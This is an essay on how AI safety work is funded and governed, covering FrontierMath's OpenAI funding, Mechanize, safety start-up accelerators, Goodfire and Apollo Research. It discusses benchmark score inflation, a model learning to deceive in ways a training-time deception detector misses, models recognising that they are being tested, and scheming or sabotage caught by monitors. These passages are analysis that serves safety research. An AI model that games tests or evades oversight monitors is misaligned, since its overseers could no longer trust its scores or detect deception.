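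OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath surprised many of the people who had written its problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025), a contractor using the name Meemi complained on LessWrong that Epoch hadn't told contributors where the money came from. The more than 60 mathematicians who worked on the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had asked them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Meemi believed most of them expected that only Epoch would run the test and have the answers.

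Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but had not done this consistently and had never named the lab. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding and access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* soon made this excuse look weaker. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. Some commenters suspected that Epoch had kept quiet because mathematicians would have refused to take part. Another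 raised the possibility that different people had recruited the mathematicians and negotiated with OpenAI, and that nobody had thought it through.

Epoch also explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had the questions and worked solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the questions. Besiroglu had earlier called the holdout unseen by OpenAI, which was an overstatement. Epoch was still finishing the holdout in January, so it couldn't have used it to check o3's December score. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could practise on problems that its competitors couldn't see without its consent.

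Epoch says the benchmark was expensive and that it approached several possible funders before OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Open Philanthropy, which was Epoch's main supporter at the time according to Slashdot, could have covered that. Either it didn't want to, or Epoch preferred a sponsor that would also contribute technical expertise, which Epoch says OpenAI did. A shortage of donors for this project is therefore a plausible reason for the deal, although Epoch as a whole was not short of grants.

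Contributors had several reasons to object. Some would have refused to work for OpenAI at any price, and others may have accepted lower pay because they thought they were helping a charity. Those worried about AI risk thought they were building a benchmark that would show when AI was becoming dangerously capable. But OpenAI could run it whenever it liked, which could also help the company find out faster which experimental designs worked. One commenter, however, thought that informing the public was probably worth some acceleration of AI development. Reasonable people could take either view, so Epoch should have let the mathematicians decide for themselves.

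### How access to answers could distort a score

The crudest way to cheat would be to train a model on the problems and solutions, so that it reproduces answers it couldn't have worked out. Besiroglu reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't do this. Readers were astonished that Epoch hadn't got it in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to sign anything. A contributor pointed out that a written promise might not help much, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it, and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

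A developer can also inflate a score without training on any of the problems, even unintentionally, by using the same test to choose a version of its model and to measure that version's ability. Suppose it has twenty versions, each of which would solve 20% of such problems on average. On a test of 300 problems, luck typically moves a score by about two percentage points in either direction. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the twenty will score about 24%, and publishing that score would overstate the version's ability by about four points.

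But luck of this kind can't explain o3's result. If all twenty versions could really solve only 2% of the problems, the best would score only about 3.5%. To reach 25% by using the test, OpenAI would have had to do something more deliberate, such as training on the answers or producing a lot of practice material that closely resembled the problems. Such material would make the model better at FrontierMath, but the score would then exaggerate its ability in research mathematics in general.

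Nat McAleese, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing makes the claim more believable. One commenter noted that work on the problems had begun only around September, which left OpenAI little time to use them before December. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, also thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently. The critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Fortune (2025). That criticism may be fair, since OpenAI announced a record on a test while saying so little about owning it, but it doesn't show that the record was false.

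The holdout set of 50 problems is a more direct check. If o3 could really solve 25% of the problems, it should get about 12 or 13 of these right, while a model that had memorised the other answers and could otherwise solve only 2% would get about one. The holdout would therefore probably expose blatant cheating, but it is too small to reveal a modest exaggeration, because a model with a true success rate of 25% could easily get anywhere from 7 to 18 right by chance. OpenAI also has the holdout questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

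Epoch contacted the contributors individually and changed its policy, promising to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information. This addresses the original wrong, since mathematicians who know the terms can decline to take part. But the promise didn't change the terms. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, which it would also own. When readers asked about Epoch's next benchmark, on using computers, an employee guessed that it would stay private but declined to commit Epoch to that. Disclosure also doesn't remove an organisation's wish to please a large customer. Evaluators' rules on payment by developers need to address that separately.

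### Mechanize

Three months after apologising to the mathematicians, Besiroglu left Epoch, which he had co-founded in 2022. On 17 April 2025 he and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a start-up that would work towards "the full automation of the economy". *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) described a business selling simulated workplaces, tests and training data to AI developers. They estimated total American wages at about $18 trillion a year and global wages at more than three times that, and called the potential market "absurdly large".

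AI models can learn by trial and error in a simulated workplace. A developer might, for example, give a model a mock accounts office with an inbox, a spreadsheet and a month of invoices, some of them wrong. The model tries to reconcile the accounts, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. After many thousands of attempts, the model gets better at long and messy tasks. Building the office and a checker that the model can't fool takes much of the same skill as designing a good benchmark. People who had spent years at Epoch studying where AI models fall short were well placed to sell that skill.

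Mechanize named six investors:

- Nat Friedman
- Daniel Gross
- Patrick Collison
- Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI
- Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher
- Marcus Abramovitch

Friedman, Gross and Collison had earlier invested in Conjecture, and Friedman had funded the pilot of FrontierMath. The same few investors had supported a lab that hoped to make AI safe, a test that many people saw as a warning system, and a company openly trying to speed up AI. These investors back many projects and apparently didn't require founders to be worried about catastrophe, so the overlap doesn't suggest a coordinated plan.

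The announcement drew wide criticism, which Dyos (2025) reported within a week in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Much of the public objected to the company's aim of replacing every worker. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summarised effective altruists' more specific complaint that donors who feared AI might kill everyone had paid for research at Epoch, and three of its researchers were now helping AI to replace people. The commenter put Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch at $9 million. Forum member casebash called the move "a massive burning of the commons".

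casebash's worry was partly about trust. People who are trying to make AI go well share ideas more freely with a forecasting group if they don't expect its staff to use them for profit. Forecasters also need colleagues who disagree with them, and casebash thought it valuable to hire people who were less worried about AI. But if such people later use what they have learned to accelerate it, funders will become warier of hiring them or of supporting the group at all. Another commenter thought it worrying that optimists could easily find well-paid work that depended on their staying optimistic.

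Barnett replied that he didn't share his critics' view of the risk. He thought faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that it wouldn't predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that automating all labour could create "vast abundance", according to Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere* (2025). TechCrunch raised the possibility that the wealth would just go to whoever owned the machines, which is a problem even if AI stays under human control.

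Barnett's reply addresses whether Mechanize is harmful, but not whether its founders owed something to the people who had funded their earlier work. They could owe something even if they were right about AI. Similarly, someone who takes a salary from an anti-smoking charity and then joins a tobacco company owes the charity's donors an explanation, even if his reasons are sincere.

A better defence on that point is that Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts, and they got them. Even casebash still regarded Epoch as the first place to look on many questions. Grants don't normally come with a promise about what researchers will do for the rest of their careers, and none of the critics pointed to one here. The founders hadn't hidden their opinions either. Barnett and Erdil had publicly argued against the usual case for AI risk well before they left, so funders could have found out what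 they thought.

If the founders had used Epoch's unpublished benchmarks or code without paying, they would have taken charitable property for private gain, and Epoch's directors would have had a duty to object. Skills, contacts and a reputation are different because staff take them from every job, and AI safety has often benefited. Anthropic's founders learned their trade at OpenAI, and researchers who leave AI companies to warn about them rely on knowledge that those companies paid for. Requiring people to get their former funders' approval for how they use what they learned would silence many of the critics whom safety donors most want to hear.

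The claim that Mechanize's founders misused donated resources is weak if it means that they broke an agreement or took something that wasn't theirs. It is stronger as a complaint about what the donations led to. Epoch had sought donations and staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared their concerns, and the reputation it gained there and elsewhere helped make its researchers attractive to investors. Although nobody had tricked them, donors had good reason to feel that they had helped launch something they opposed.

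Critics struggled to find a remedy. casebash, endorsing an answer from ChatGPT, suggested that forecasting groups could hire people with varied beliefs but set firm norms, and possibly contracts, against founding companies that speed up AI. Another commenter objected that such contracts would probably be unlawful and that independent-minded forecasters wouldn't sign them. The group would then be left with people who already agreed that AI was dangerous, and its forecasts would be less useful. Funders can ask about applicants' plans and decline to fund them, but applicants can change their minds after receiving a grant.

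A shortage of grants doesn't explain Mechanize, whose founders left an organisation that had received millions of dollars. They chose a product that a company indifferent to AI risk might have built, and didn't claim otherwise. casebash suspected that the chance to cash in on the AI boom had clouded their judgement, but admitted to having no way of knowing. Either the founders' stated beliefs or the prospect of getting rich would be enough to explain the decision. The two explanations will become even harder to separate, because a founder who came to think that AI was too dangerous would have to give up the company.

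Mechanize later concentrated on automating software engineering, which casebash considered even more irresponsible. The fear is that AI that can write software could improve the software behind AI itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. Barnett answered that he thought this runaway process unlikely, and that programming mattered mainly because it accounts for a large and growing share of office workers' wages. He added that he would still expect his work to do more good than harm even if he came to think the process likely. The disagreement is therefore about more than forecasts. Better evidence from Epoch about how fast AI is improving might change Barnett's estimate of when it will transform the economy, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade him to slow it down.

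## Funds and start-up programmes for safety companies, 2023 to 2026

Mechanize's founders found rich investors, including Nat Friedman, who had already funded work at Epoch. Most safety researchers don't know such investors. From about 2023, several funds and training programmes offered them introductions, co-founders and a first investment. Most of this money could go only to companies, so people who might once have started a small charity had a reason to start a business instead.

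In December 2023, Eric Ho noted in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that only a few organisations were just beginning to appear to fund AI safety companies (Ho, 2023). Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left because he was worried about catastrophe from AI. One reader pointed him to Lionheart Ventures, a fund that looks for investments that reduce extreme risks.

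### What the programmes give and what they want

Catalyze Impact, a non-profit incubator, matches co-founders and introduces them to funders. Entrepreneur First, a London investor that backs people before they have a company, ran a programme called def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Fifty Years, the venture firm that led Elicit's seed round, runs 5050, a course for researchers who might become founders, which has an AI safety stream. Juniper Ventures is a venture fund for AI safety companies, and Halcyon combines a venture fund with a grant-making charity.

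Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco, takes both charitable and commercial money. It ran its second batch from January to April 2026 and planned for five to ten teams working on AI security and assurance. In its appeal on Manifund, it reported $53,000 in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the previous year, along with money from private investors. It asked Manifund's users to invest rather than donate. Manifund would act as fiscal sponsor, and any profit would go into the user's Manifund balance.

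The investment was a SAFE, a short contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. The company never has to repay the money. But a SAFE usually pays off only if the company raises more money or someone buys it, so it adds to the pressure to grow.

*Build the Future of AI Safety*, which seems to be an early version of Seldon's website, offered each company $500,000 to $1 million and office space. According to the site, Seldon would judge applicants on their potential effect on AI safety and their commercial viability. Seldon may have made smaller investments in practice, since funding ten companies on those terms would have cost at least $5 million.

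Seldon's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Its companies together went on to raise more than $10 million and won contracts with AI developers including Anthropic and xAI. When a commenter asked how much of this would have happened anyway, Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran answered that Seldon had brought at least $565,000 into the companies' funding rounds, less than 6% of the total. He also claimed that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor, helped companies become public benefit corporations and supported changes to "more viable business models". He thought it had affected the companies' strategic direction less, because their founders had strong opinions.

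Seldon listed founders drifting away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its programme could fail. It expected its advice on governance to help prevent this, but its advice on finding customers may cause founders who follow it to drift.

The people running these programmes also know one another well. Nick Fitz of Juniper advises Seldon. When Austin Chen approved Seldon's appeal on Manifund, he disclosed in the same comment that his team had hosted Seldon's first batch at a workspace called Mox. A reviewer with no connection to Seldon would have known less about its work.

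### Can customers correct research?

Supporters of safety start-ups argue that researchers who live on grants can spend years on the wrong problem because they need to persuade only grantmakers and one another. They say a company finds out sooner, because if nobody buys its monitoring tool, either the tool doesn't work, customers haven't heard of it, or they don't have the problem it solves. They also say that sales spread good research to people who would never read it. A bank's managers can compare the price of a safeguard with the cost of an embarrassing mistake without having an opinion about AI catastrophe. Once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require them to have it.

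The supporters compare AI safety to preventing card fraud. A payment passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor, the card network and at least one bank, so it would be foolish to look for fraud only at the bank. An AI agent's action also passes through several companies' software before it has any effect. Most of those companies are not AI labs, so a researcher who joins a lab may never see where a problem starts.

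The other argument for starting companies is that they can raise more money. Investors put roughly $190 billion into AI start-ups in 2025. One new company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. A company can also look for a new investor if it loses one, whereas a charity may be unable to replace its main donor.

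This is a good argument for tools whose failures customers can see. But sales show only that somebody wants a product. Conjecture's customers could tell it whether Verbalize transcribed their meetings correctly, but that feedback would not have helped with alignment. The supporters accept that many start-ups will drift, and think this is often healthy because the original plan was bad. They will sometimes be right, but founders can say the same about any retreat from safety, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.

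In 2023 Ho listed eleven ideas for what this market might buy. They included auditing, monitoring, attacking a client's model to find its weaknesses, tightly restricted AI agents, and software for interpretability and for testing language models. He guessed that companies would eventually spend between 4% and 9% of their AI budgets on managing risk and complying with rules, as he thought they did in finance and cybersecurity. Many of the companies he had in mind would start with present-day problems, which would put them in a position to work on catastrophic ones later.

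But Ho himself expected that most of what customers monitored would be mundane. Suppose a bank's AI model makes mistakes that cost it $2 million a year. A safety tool would halve them, saving the bank $1 million. It would also reduce the yearly chance of a worldwide catastrophe costing $10 trillion by one in a million, which is worth $10 million to the world. But the bank can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so that protection is worth only $10,000 to it. If a rival tool prevents 60% of the mistakes and does nothing about catastrophe, the bank will buy the rival. The company selling the first tool must then get better at catching mistakes or close, and either way its engineers will stop working on preventing catastrophe.

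Regulation could change the bank's choice, and some tools may reduce both kinds of harm, as Apollo Research argues and its seed-round investors are now betting. In a 2023 reply to Ho, a commenter from Apollo was less hopeful. He imagined a company that sets out to test the most advanced AI models because they are the most dangerous. Only a few developers make such models, but many firms will pay for tests of ordinary ones. Each step towards the larger market seems reasonable at the time, and before the founders notice the pattern, they have hired people who only want to ship products and taken money from investors who only want sales. He advised accepting money only from funders who fully understood the mission, which is easier for a founder with several offers.

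### Luthien: the accelerator required a company

Luthien is a young group that wants to sell safety products to people who use AI coding agents. It began as a non-profit and announced in early 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Its stated reasons were unusually practical. It had joined Seldon's second batch, which "requires a for-profit structure", and it was still waiting for the American tax authority to let donors deduct their gifts. Grants also moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence. Companies were adopting coding agents quickly, and Luthien wanted to ship products as soon as possible.

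The accelerator's rule explains why Luthien changed its legal form that winter. Slow grants and the growing market for coding agents both help explain why it applied to the accelerator. Luthien still had money from donors, and had to contact them to settle case by case what to do with it. A charity that already had its tax status and could get an answer from a grantmaker in a month would have had less reason to convert, but any software start-up would still have wanted to sell to the coding-agent market.

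Luthien also said it had no intellectual property to transfer, because its founders had assigned their work directly to the new company when they incorporated it. This avoided the question of price that arose with Elicit, unless the charity had paid for some of that work and so owned it. Luthien did not specify in the announcement what the grants had paid for.

Luthien's founders hold shares that carry seven votes each. If selling new shares reduced their stake to 42%, as in the earlier example of a lab that raises three rounds, they would still cast 84% of the votes. They would keep a majority as long as they owned more than an eighth of the company. The charter also allows an outside "Mission Guardian", somewhat like Anthropic's trust, to choose a director, but the founders have put off filling the seat and set no deadline. Both founders have signed pledges to the mission. For now, only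 they can refuse profitable but harmful work, and outsiders have to trust them, as at Conjecture.

### Coordinal: too little of either kind of money

Coordinal Research wanted to automate safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of its steps. The idea took shape in late 2024, and the technical founder went through Catalyze Impact to find a co-founder.

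The founders spent much of early 2025 applying for grants and got none. That April, an investor who had earlier turned them down agreed to put in $125,000 through a SAFE. The founders had debated for months whether to be a charity or a company, until one of them spent a day incorporating a company in Delaware. They chose a company partly because grantmakers were slow and partly because they hoped it could raise larger sums quickly.

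Coordinal joined Fifty Years' course in September. The founders in the course's safety stream largely agreed that investors would mostly fund security software that sits between a business and its AI model, and that anyone who wanted serious funding would have to give up much of their safety plan. Coordinal's two co-founders parted in October, and a second partnership ended in January 2026.

The remaining founder then spent about $30,000 on computing in a final push for a high score on RE-Bench and an app that any researcher could use. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Coordinal's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, on a scale where the benchmark's reference solution scores 1. In mid-February a friend tried the app and couldn't work out the interface.

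That demonstration is the best evidence in this story in favour of start-ups. Coordinal had built several hundred thousand lines of code and shown it to very few people, and it learned from one user's confusion what it had not learned in a year of private work. The founder reached the same conclusion and wished the RE-Bench results had come six to ten months earlier.

But Coordinal's larger problem was that AI developers kept building the same things, and customers wouldn't have solved that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made an early version of Coordinal's software redundant, and other features later appeared in the developers' own tools. Coefficient Giving considered a one-year budget of $1 million but declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience. Coordinal is now dormant. Its founder believes a small grant can do harm by keeping people going without letting them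 do the work, and $125,000 fits that description because more than half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest would cover two Bay Area salaries for at most six months.

Failed founders have reasons to blame their funders, but a founder of Coordinal also admitted to trying to do three jobs at once and being too proud to produce the impact estimates that grantmakers like. Coordinal became a company largely because grants were slow and scarce. It had no product that the market wanted, and it closed without having to choose between safety and a large sum of money.

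### Goodfire: interpretability as a product

Interpretability software was the tenth idea on Ho's list. He thought it was early for such a business, and that the company would probably have to give the software away and charge companies for support. In 2024 he founded Goodfire to build it, with Tom McGrath, who had led a research team at Google DeepMind, and Dan Balsam.

Goodfire's first main product, Ember, gave customers access to the concepts a model represents internally. If a model flatters its users, for example, an engineer might find the internal signal that accompanies flattery and turn it down, instead of relying on rewritten instructions. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, from April 2025, lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as one of the others. Dario Amodei said Anthropic considered this kind of research "among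 the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable.

The announcement doesn't give the size of Anthropic's stake. Even a small stake is awkward for Goodfire, which wants to serve Anthropic's competitors, but the investment also showed customers that a leading interpretability group thought Goodfire's work was good. Anthropic isn't among the investors named in the next round.

That round came on 5 February 2026. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, B Capital led an investment of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company. Eric Schmidt, who had backed Anthropic's first round, also took part. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, put Goodfire's total funding at $209 million, so it must have raised about $9 million before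 2025. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) lists Juniper, a safety fund, among the existing investors, so Juniper had invested before the company was valued at $1 billion.

Goodfire has kept publishing research. In January 2026 it reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which it found by working out what a biology company's AI model had learned from chemical marks on DNA. Soon afterwards it described a training method that uses a model's internal signals and that halved the false statements one language model made up. In June it published work on detecting when a model has identified a situation as a test, the problem a reader had raised about Encultured's game. It had also obtained a security certificate that large corporate customers often ask for.

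In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. The post drew both praise and scepticism from other AI researchers. If he is right, all safety researchers will benefit, including those who aren't Goodfire customers.

### Training against the detector

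The strongest criticism of Goodfire is about training. In *Intentional Design*, which Goodfire published with its 2026 funding round, McGrath called today's training an expensive lottery ticket and proposed using interpretability to guide what a model learns. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objected that this resembles what safety researchers call the most forbidden technique.

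If engineers penalise a model during training whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its internal activity, the model may become honest. But it may also learn to deceive in a way the detector misses, since training rewards both outcomes equally. The detector stops firing in either case, so the engineers can no longer use it to tell whether the model is honest. They could keep a second detector out of training and use it to check the model, but it might also fail if it relies on similar signals.

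One commenter thought Goodfire's approach might avoid this problem because it aims to break each training update into meaningful parts and choose which ones to apply, instead of penalising whatever the detector flags. The commenter didn't know whether this difference was enough, and there is no public test of it on a large deceptive model.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defended the work. Its author, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that people at Anthropic's fellowship programme and the safety group FAR had drawn little complaint for studying the same thing. The author wasn't sure that developers should ever use such methods on their most advanced models, but thought the field needed to find out. This seems right as a defence of the research, but it is less reassuring about a company with investors. Such a company may already have sold a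 method by the time it finds that the method degrades the detector, whereas an academic could publish the finding and move on.

A related worry is that Goodfire will speed up AI development, since a model that makes up fewer facts is safer for a hospital to use and also worth more money. In the comments on the same defence, a critic couldn't see how investors expected to recover more than $1.2 billion unless Goodfire helped train frontier models, the most advanced ones. Someone replied that scientific discoveries might be lucrative, or that investors were gambling on an exciting field. In another LessWrong thread, *themanxloiner's Shortform*, McGrath had said he didn't expect developers to use Goodfire's techniques in training frontier models. The critic gave him some credit for this but asked how Goodfire would make a profit otherwise.

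### OpenAI's interest

By November 2026 the critic's guess looked more likely to be right. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation when investors bought shares nine months earlier.

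No sale followed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. Goodfire is to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to make models safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He is right that it is an odd kind of independent assessment, since Goodfire had recently discussed selling itself to OpenAI and is partly owned by one of OpenAI's main rivals.

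The arrangement involves Goodfire in frontier training, as the critic expected its funding would. Monitoring a training run is different from steering it, and could give early warning of a dangerous model. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI is training models against Goodfire's detectors, but a customer who likes the monitoring will probably ask for help with steering too.

Mowshowitz also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own. If so, its founders passed up a great deal of money. That counts in their favour, but less than Dan Hendrycks's decision to give away his Gray Swan shares, because Goodfire's founders kept theirs. Goodfire's value had just quadrupled, so they may have refused simply because they expected a better offer.

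### Who chose whom?

Ho wrote down the idea for Goodfire before it had investors, but he had been looking for ideas that venture capitalists could back. Investors can shape a field this way without rejecting anyone, because founders drop unprofitable projects before meeting investors.

A venture firm's investment does not show that it believed in interpretability. In *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, Work-Bench recalls that it had known Ho for more than eight years and had first backed him at RippleMatch. It may have been persuaded about AI safety, or willing to fund whatever Ho did next. Juniper and Anthropic had clearer reasons to care about the subject, and Goodfire's founders may have sought them out for that, though neither announcement mentions the founders turning an investor away.

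The evidence that funders made the choices is stronger for the smaller groups. Seldon screened applicants for commercial promise and required Luthien to be a company. Fifty Years' safety founders learned which plans would attract money. Coordinal took the only investment it was offered. Accepting money only from people who share the mission was good advice for Ho, who had already built a successful company and could wait for a better offer.

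## Apollo Research becomes a company, 2026

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, spent more than two and a half years as a charitable project before announcing on 20 January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Unlike Goodfire, which was a company from the start, Apollo had to buy its own research from a charity. It also had to choose investors and decide who could object if the business went wrong. Alongside the announcement, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a personal essay that defends safety products and explains when they would be a mistake.

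### What donors knew in 2023

Apollo started in London in May 2023 with a team of eight, including Lee Sharkey, formerly of Conjecture. Rethink Priorities, a research charity with close ties to effective altruism, was its fiscal sponsor. The founders planned to end the sponsorship within a year, but it lasted nearly three.

In its founding announcement, Apollo Research warned potential donors that it might become a public benefit corporation. The decision would depend on how much charitable money was available and whether Apollo could find a product that made money and increased safety. The founders thought they might sell audits, interpretability tools, or tests for weaknesses in a client's model. They were unsure whether a business could be fully compatible with their mission, and wrote that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything.

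This warning let donors who didn't want to subsidise a future company refuse or set conditions. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 the next month (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023) and later added $2,178,700 for general support. Its short public descriptions of the two grants contain no conditions about a conversion, though the grant agreements might. Apollo says it stayed open with foundations about the possibility in the following years, but it hasn't said whether any of them objected.

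### Buying the research

A charity can't simply give its property to a company owned by its former staff. Apollo Research hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then paid the non-profit that amount (Apollo Research, 2026). This should have stopped the founders from getting donor-funded property for almost nothing. Elicit is not known to have done as much when it left Ought.

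Apollo hasn't published the price, the name of the valuation firm or a list of what it bought. It also hasn't said who approved the sale for the charity. If Apollo's own leaders did, they were on both sides of the deal, whereas people with no stake in the new company would have looked after the donors' interests independently.

An outside valuation leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose donors had paid engineers $2 million to write a set of tests and monitoring tools. One valuer might value the tools at $2 million, the cost of rebuilding them. Another might estimate that they have a one-in-ten chance of earning $5 million, and value them at $500,000. Both figures are defensible, and the buyer would prefer the lower one. Some of what made Apollo attractive to investors is also hard to price, such as its researchers' experience and its good reputation with AI developers. Donors had helped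 pay for those too, as they had for the reputation that Mechanize's founders gained at Epoch.

The charity still had money to spend after the sale. Apollo hadn't settled the details in January, but said the funds would go towards the charity's mission, for example by supporting research on AI deception and on how governments should prepare for losing control of AI. The company also works on these subjects. If the charity paid it for such research, some of the purchase price would go back to the buyer. Apollo hasn't proposed this, and a rule against it would be easy to adopt. *Our blog*, Apollo's list of updates about the organisation, has no later post on what happened to the charity.

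### The investors

Fifty Years, which had led Elicit's seed round, also led Apollo's. Juniper Ventures, an investor in Goodfire, took part too. The other investors were Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo reported that investors had offered more than it wanted to take, so it could turn some away, which Coordinal never could. It said its investors understand and support its mission, which is easy to believe of a fund set up for AI safety companies but harder to judge for the rest.

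Choosing investors who care about safety could prevent a forced sale or a push into more profitable but harmful work. How much this protects Apollo depends on how the votes are divided, and Apollo hasn't published the size of the round, the company's valuation or how many votes the founders kept. If the investors bought a fifth of the shares, as is common in a seed round, they couldn't control the company alone. Later investors may be less patient, and Apollo hasn't said whether its founders have special voting shares like Luthien's.

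Two months before the conversion, Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which rules out investments, and grants outside its contracts, from companies whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must not take part in evaluating it. The seed round seems to follow these rules, since none of the named investors is an AI developer.

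But the published rules don't cover an investor who also owns shares in an AI developer and could lose money if Apollo found something alarming in that developer's model. They also don't stop Apollo from selling software to a company it evaluates. When Apollo had no shareholders and sold only its research and tests, neither problem could have arisen in the same way.

### One mission director out of three

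Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats as a "mission seat", and will also reserve the sixth seat if the board grows to six. Holders of these seats must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission before other considerations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director, runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. His record suggests that he will speak up. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from criticising the company, according to National Whistleblower Day. He then joined other current and former AI company employees in calling for a right to warn the public about AI's dangers.

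As a director, Kokotajlo can see the accounts and find out early if Apollo is cutting research to chase customers. He can argue with the other directors, and he can resign, which people would certainly notice. He would probably be less free to explain why than he was after leaving OpenAI, because directors generally have to keep board business confidential.

The other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo if they agree. Mission directors would have a third of the votes on a board of three or six, but only a quarter on a board of four and a fifth on a board of five, because the board gets a second mission director only when it reaches six members. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Apollo Research's staff page, *Our Mission*, doesn't name the other two directors. At young companies, those seats often go to a founder and the lead investor. If that is true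 here, Kokotajlo would have the deciding vote whenever the founder and investor disagreed.

The mandate may add little to existing law, which lets any director of a public benefit corporation give safety a lot of weight. It could protect Kokotajlo from a complaint that he had given safety too much weight. It would be far more useful if Apollo needed his consent to sell the company or to remove the mission from its charter, but Apollo hasn't said whether it does.

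Apollo also hasn't said who appoints the mission directors or who can remove them. If shareholders can vote Kokotajlo out, his seat protects the mission only as long as they tolerate him. Apollo said in January that it was still working on other governance measures.

Apollo also promised to keep its product team separate from its research. This could prevent sales work from taking over researchers' time and help keep donations from paying for commercial software, though Apollo hasn't published separate budgets that would let donors check. By May the division was less clear, because the new monitoring team had a research half and a product half that were supposed to learn from each other. The overlap was deliberate, since Hobbhahn's argument for the company depends on customers teaching researchers something useful about safety.

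### Hobbhahn's argument

*The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) argues that some products make AGI meaningfully safer and also earn a profit, and that people who care about safety should build them. Hobbhahn uses "AGI" more narrowly than usual, to mean AI that can automate safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months.

Hobbhahn's case depends first on whether solving customers' problems also helps with extreme risks. Businesses will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking their data, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn accepts that these problems are mostly different, but thinks they overlap in important places. For example, if a company limits which files an agent can open because it is worried about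 hackers, the same limits would restrict a model that had turned against the company. A company could also use a good monitor to detect carelessness today and sabotage later.

Hobbhahn's argument also requires today's AI to be similar enough to the dangerous AI of the future. He expects AI that can automate research to come from larger versions of current models, trained for longer on longer tasks. Even if people can no longer follow a model's private reasoning, the model will probably still write code and use other software in ways they can read. He says anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject his argument, and he is much less sure that it holds for superintelligence.

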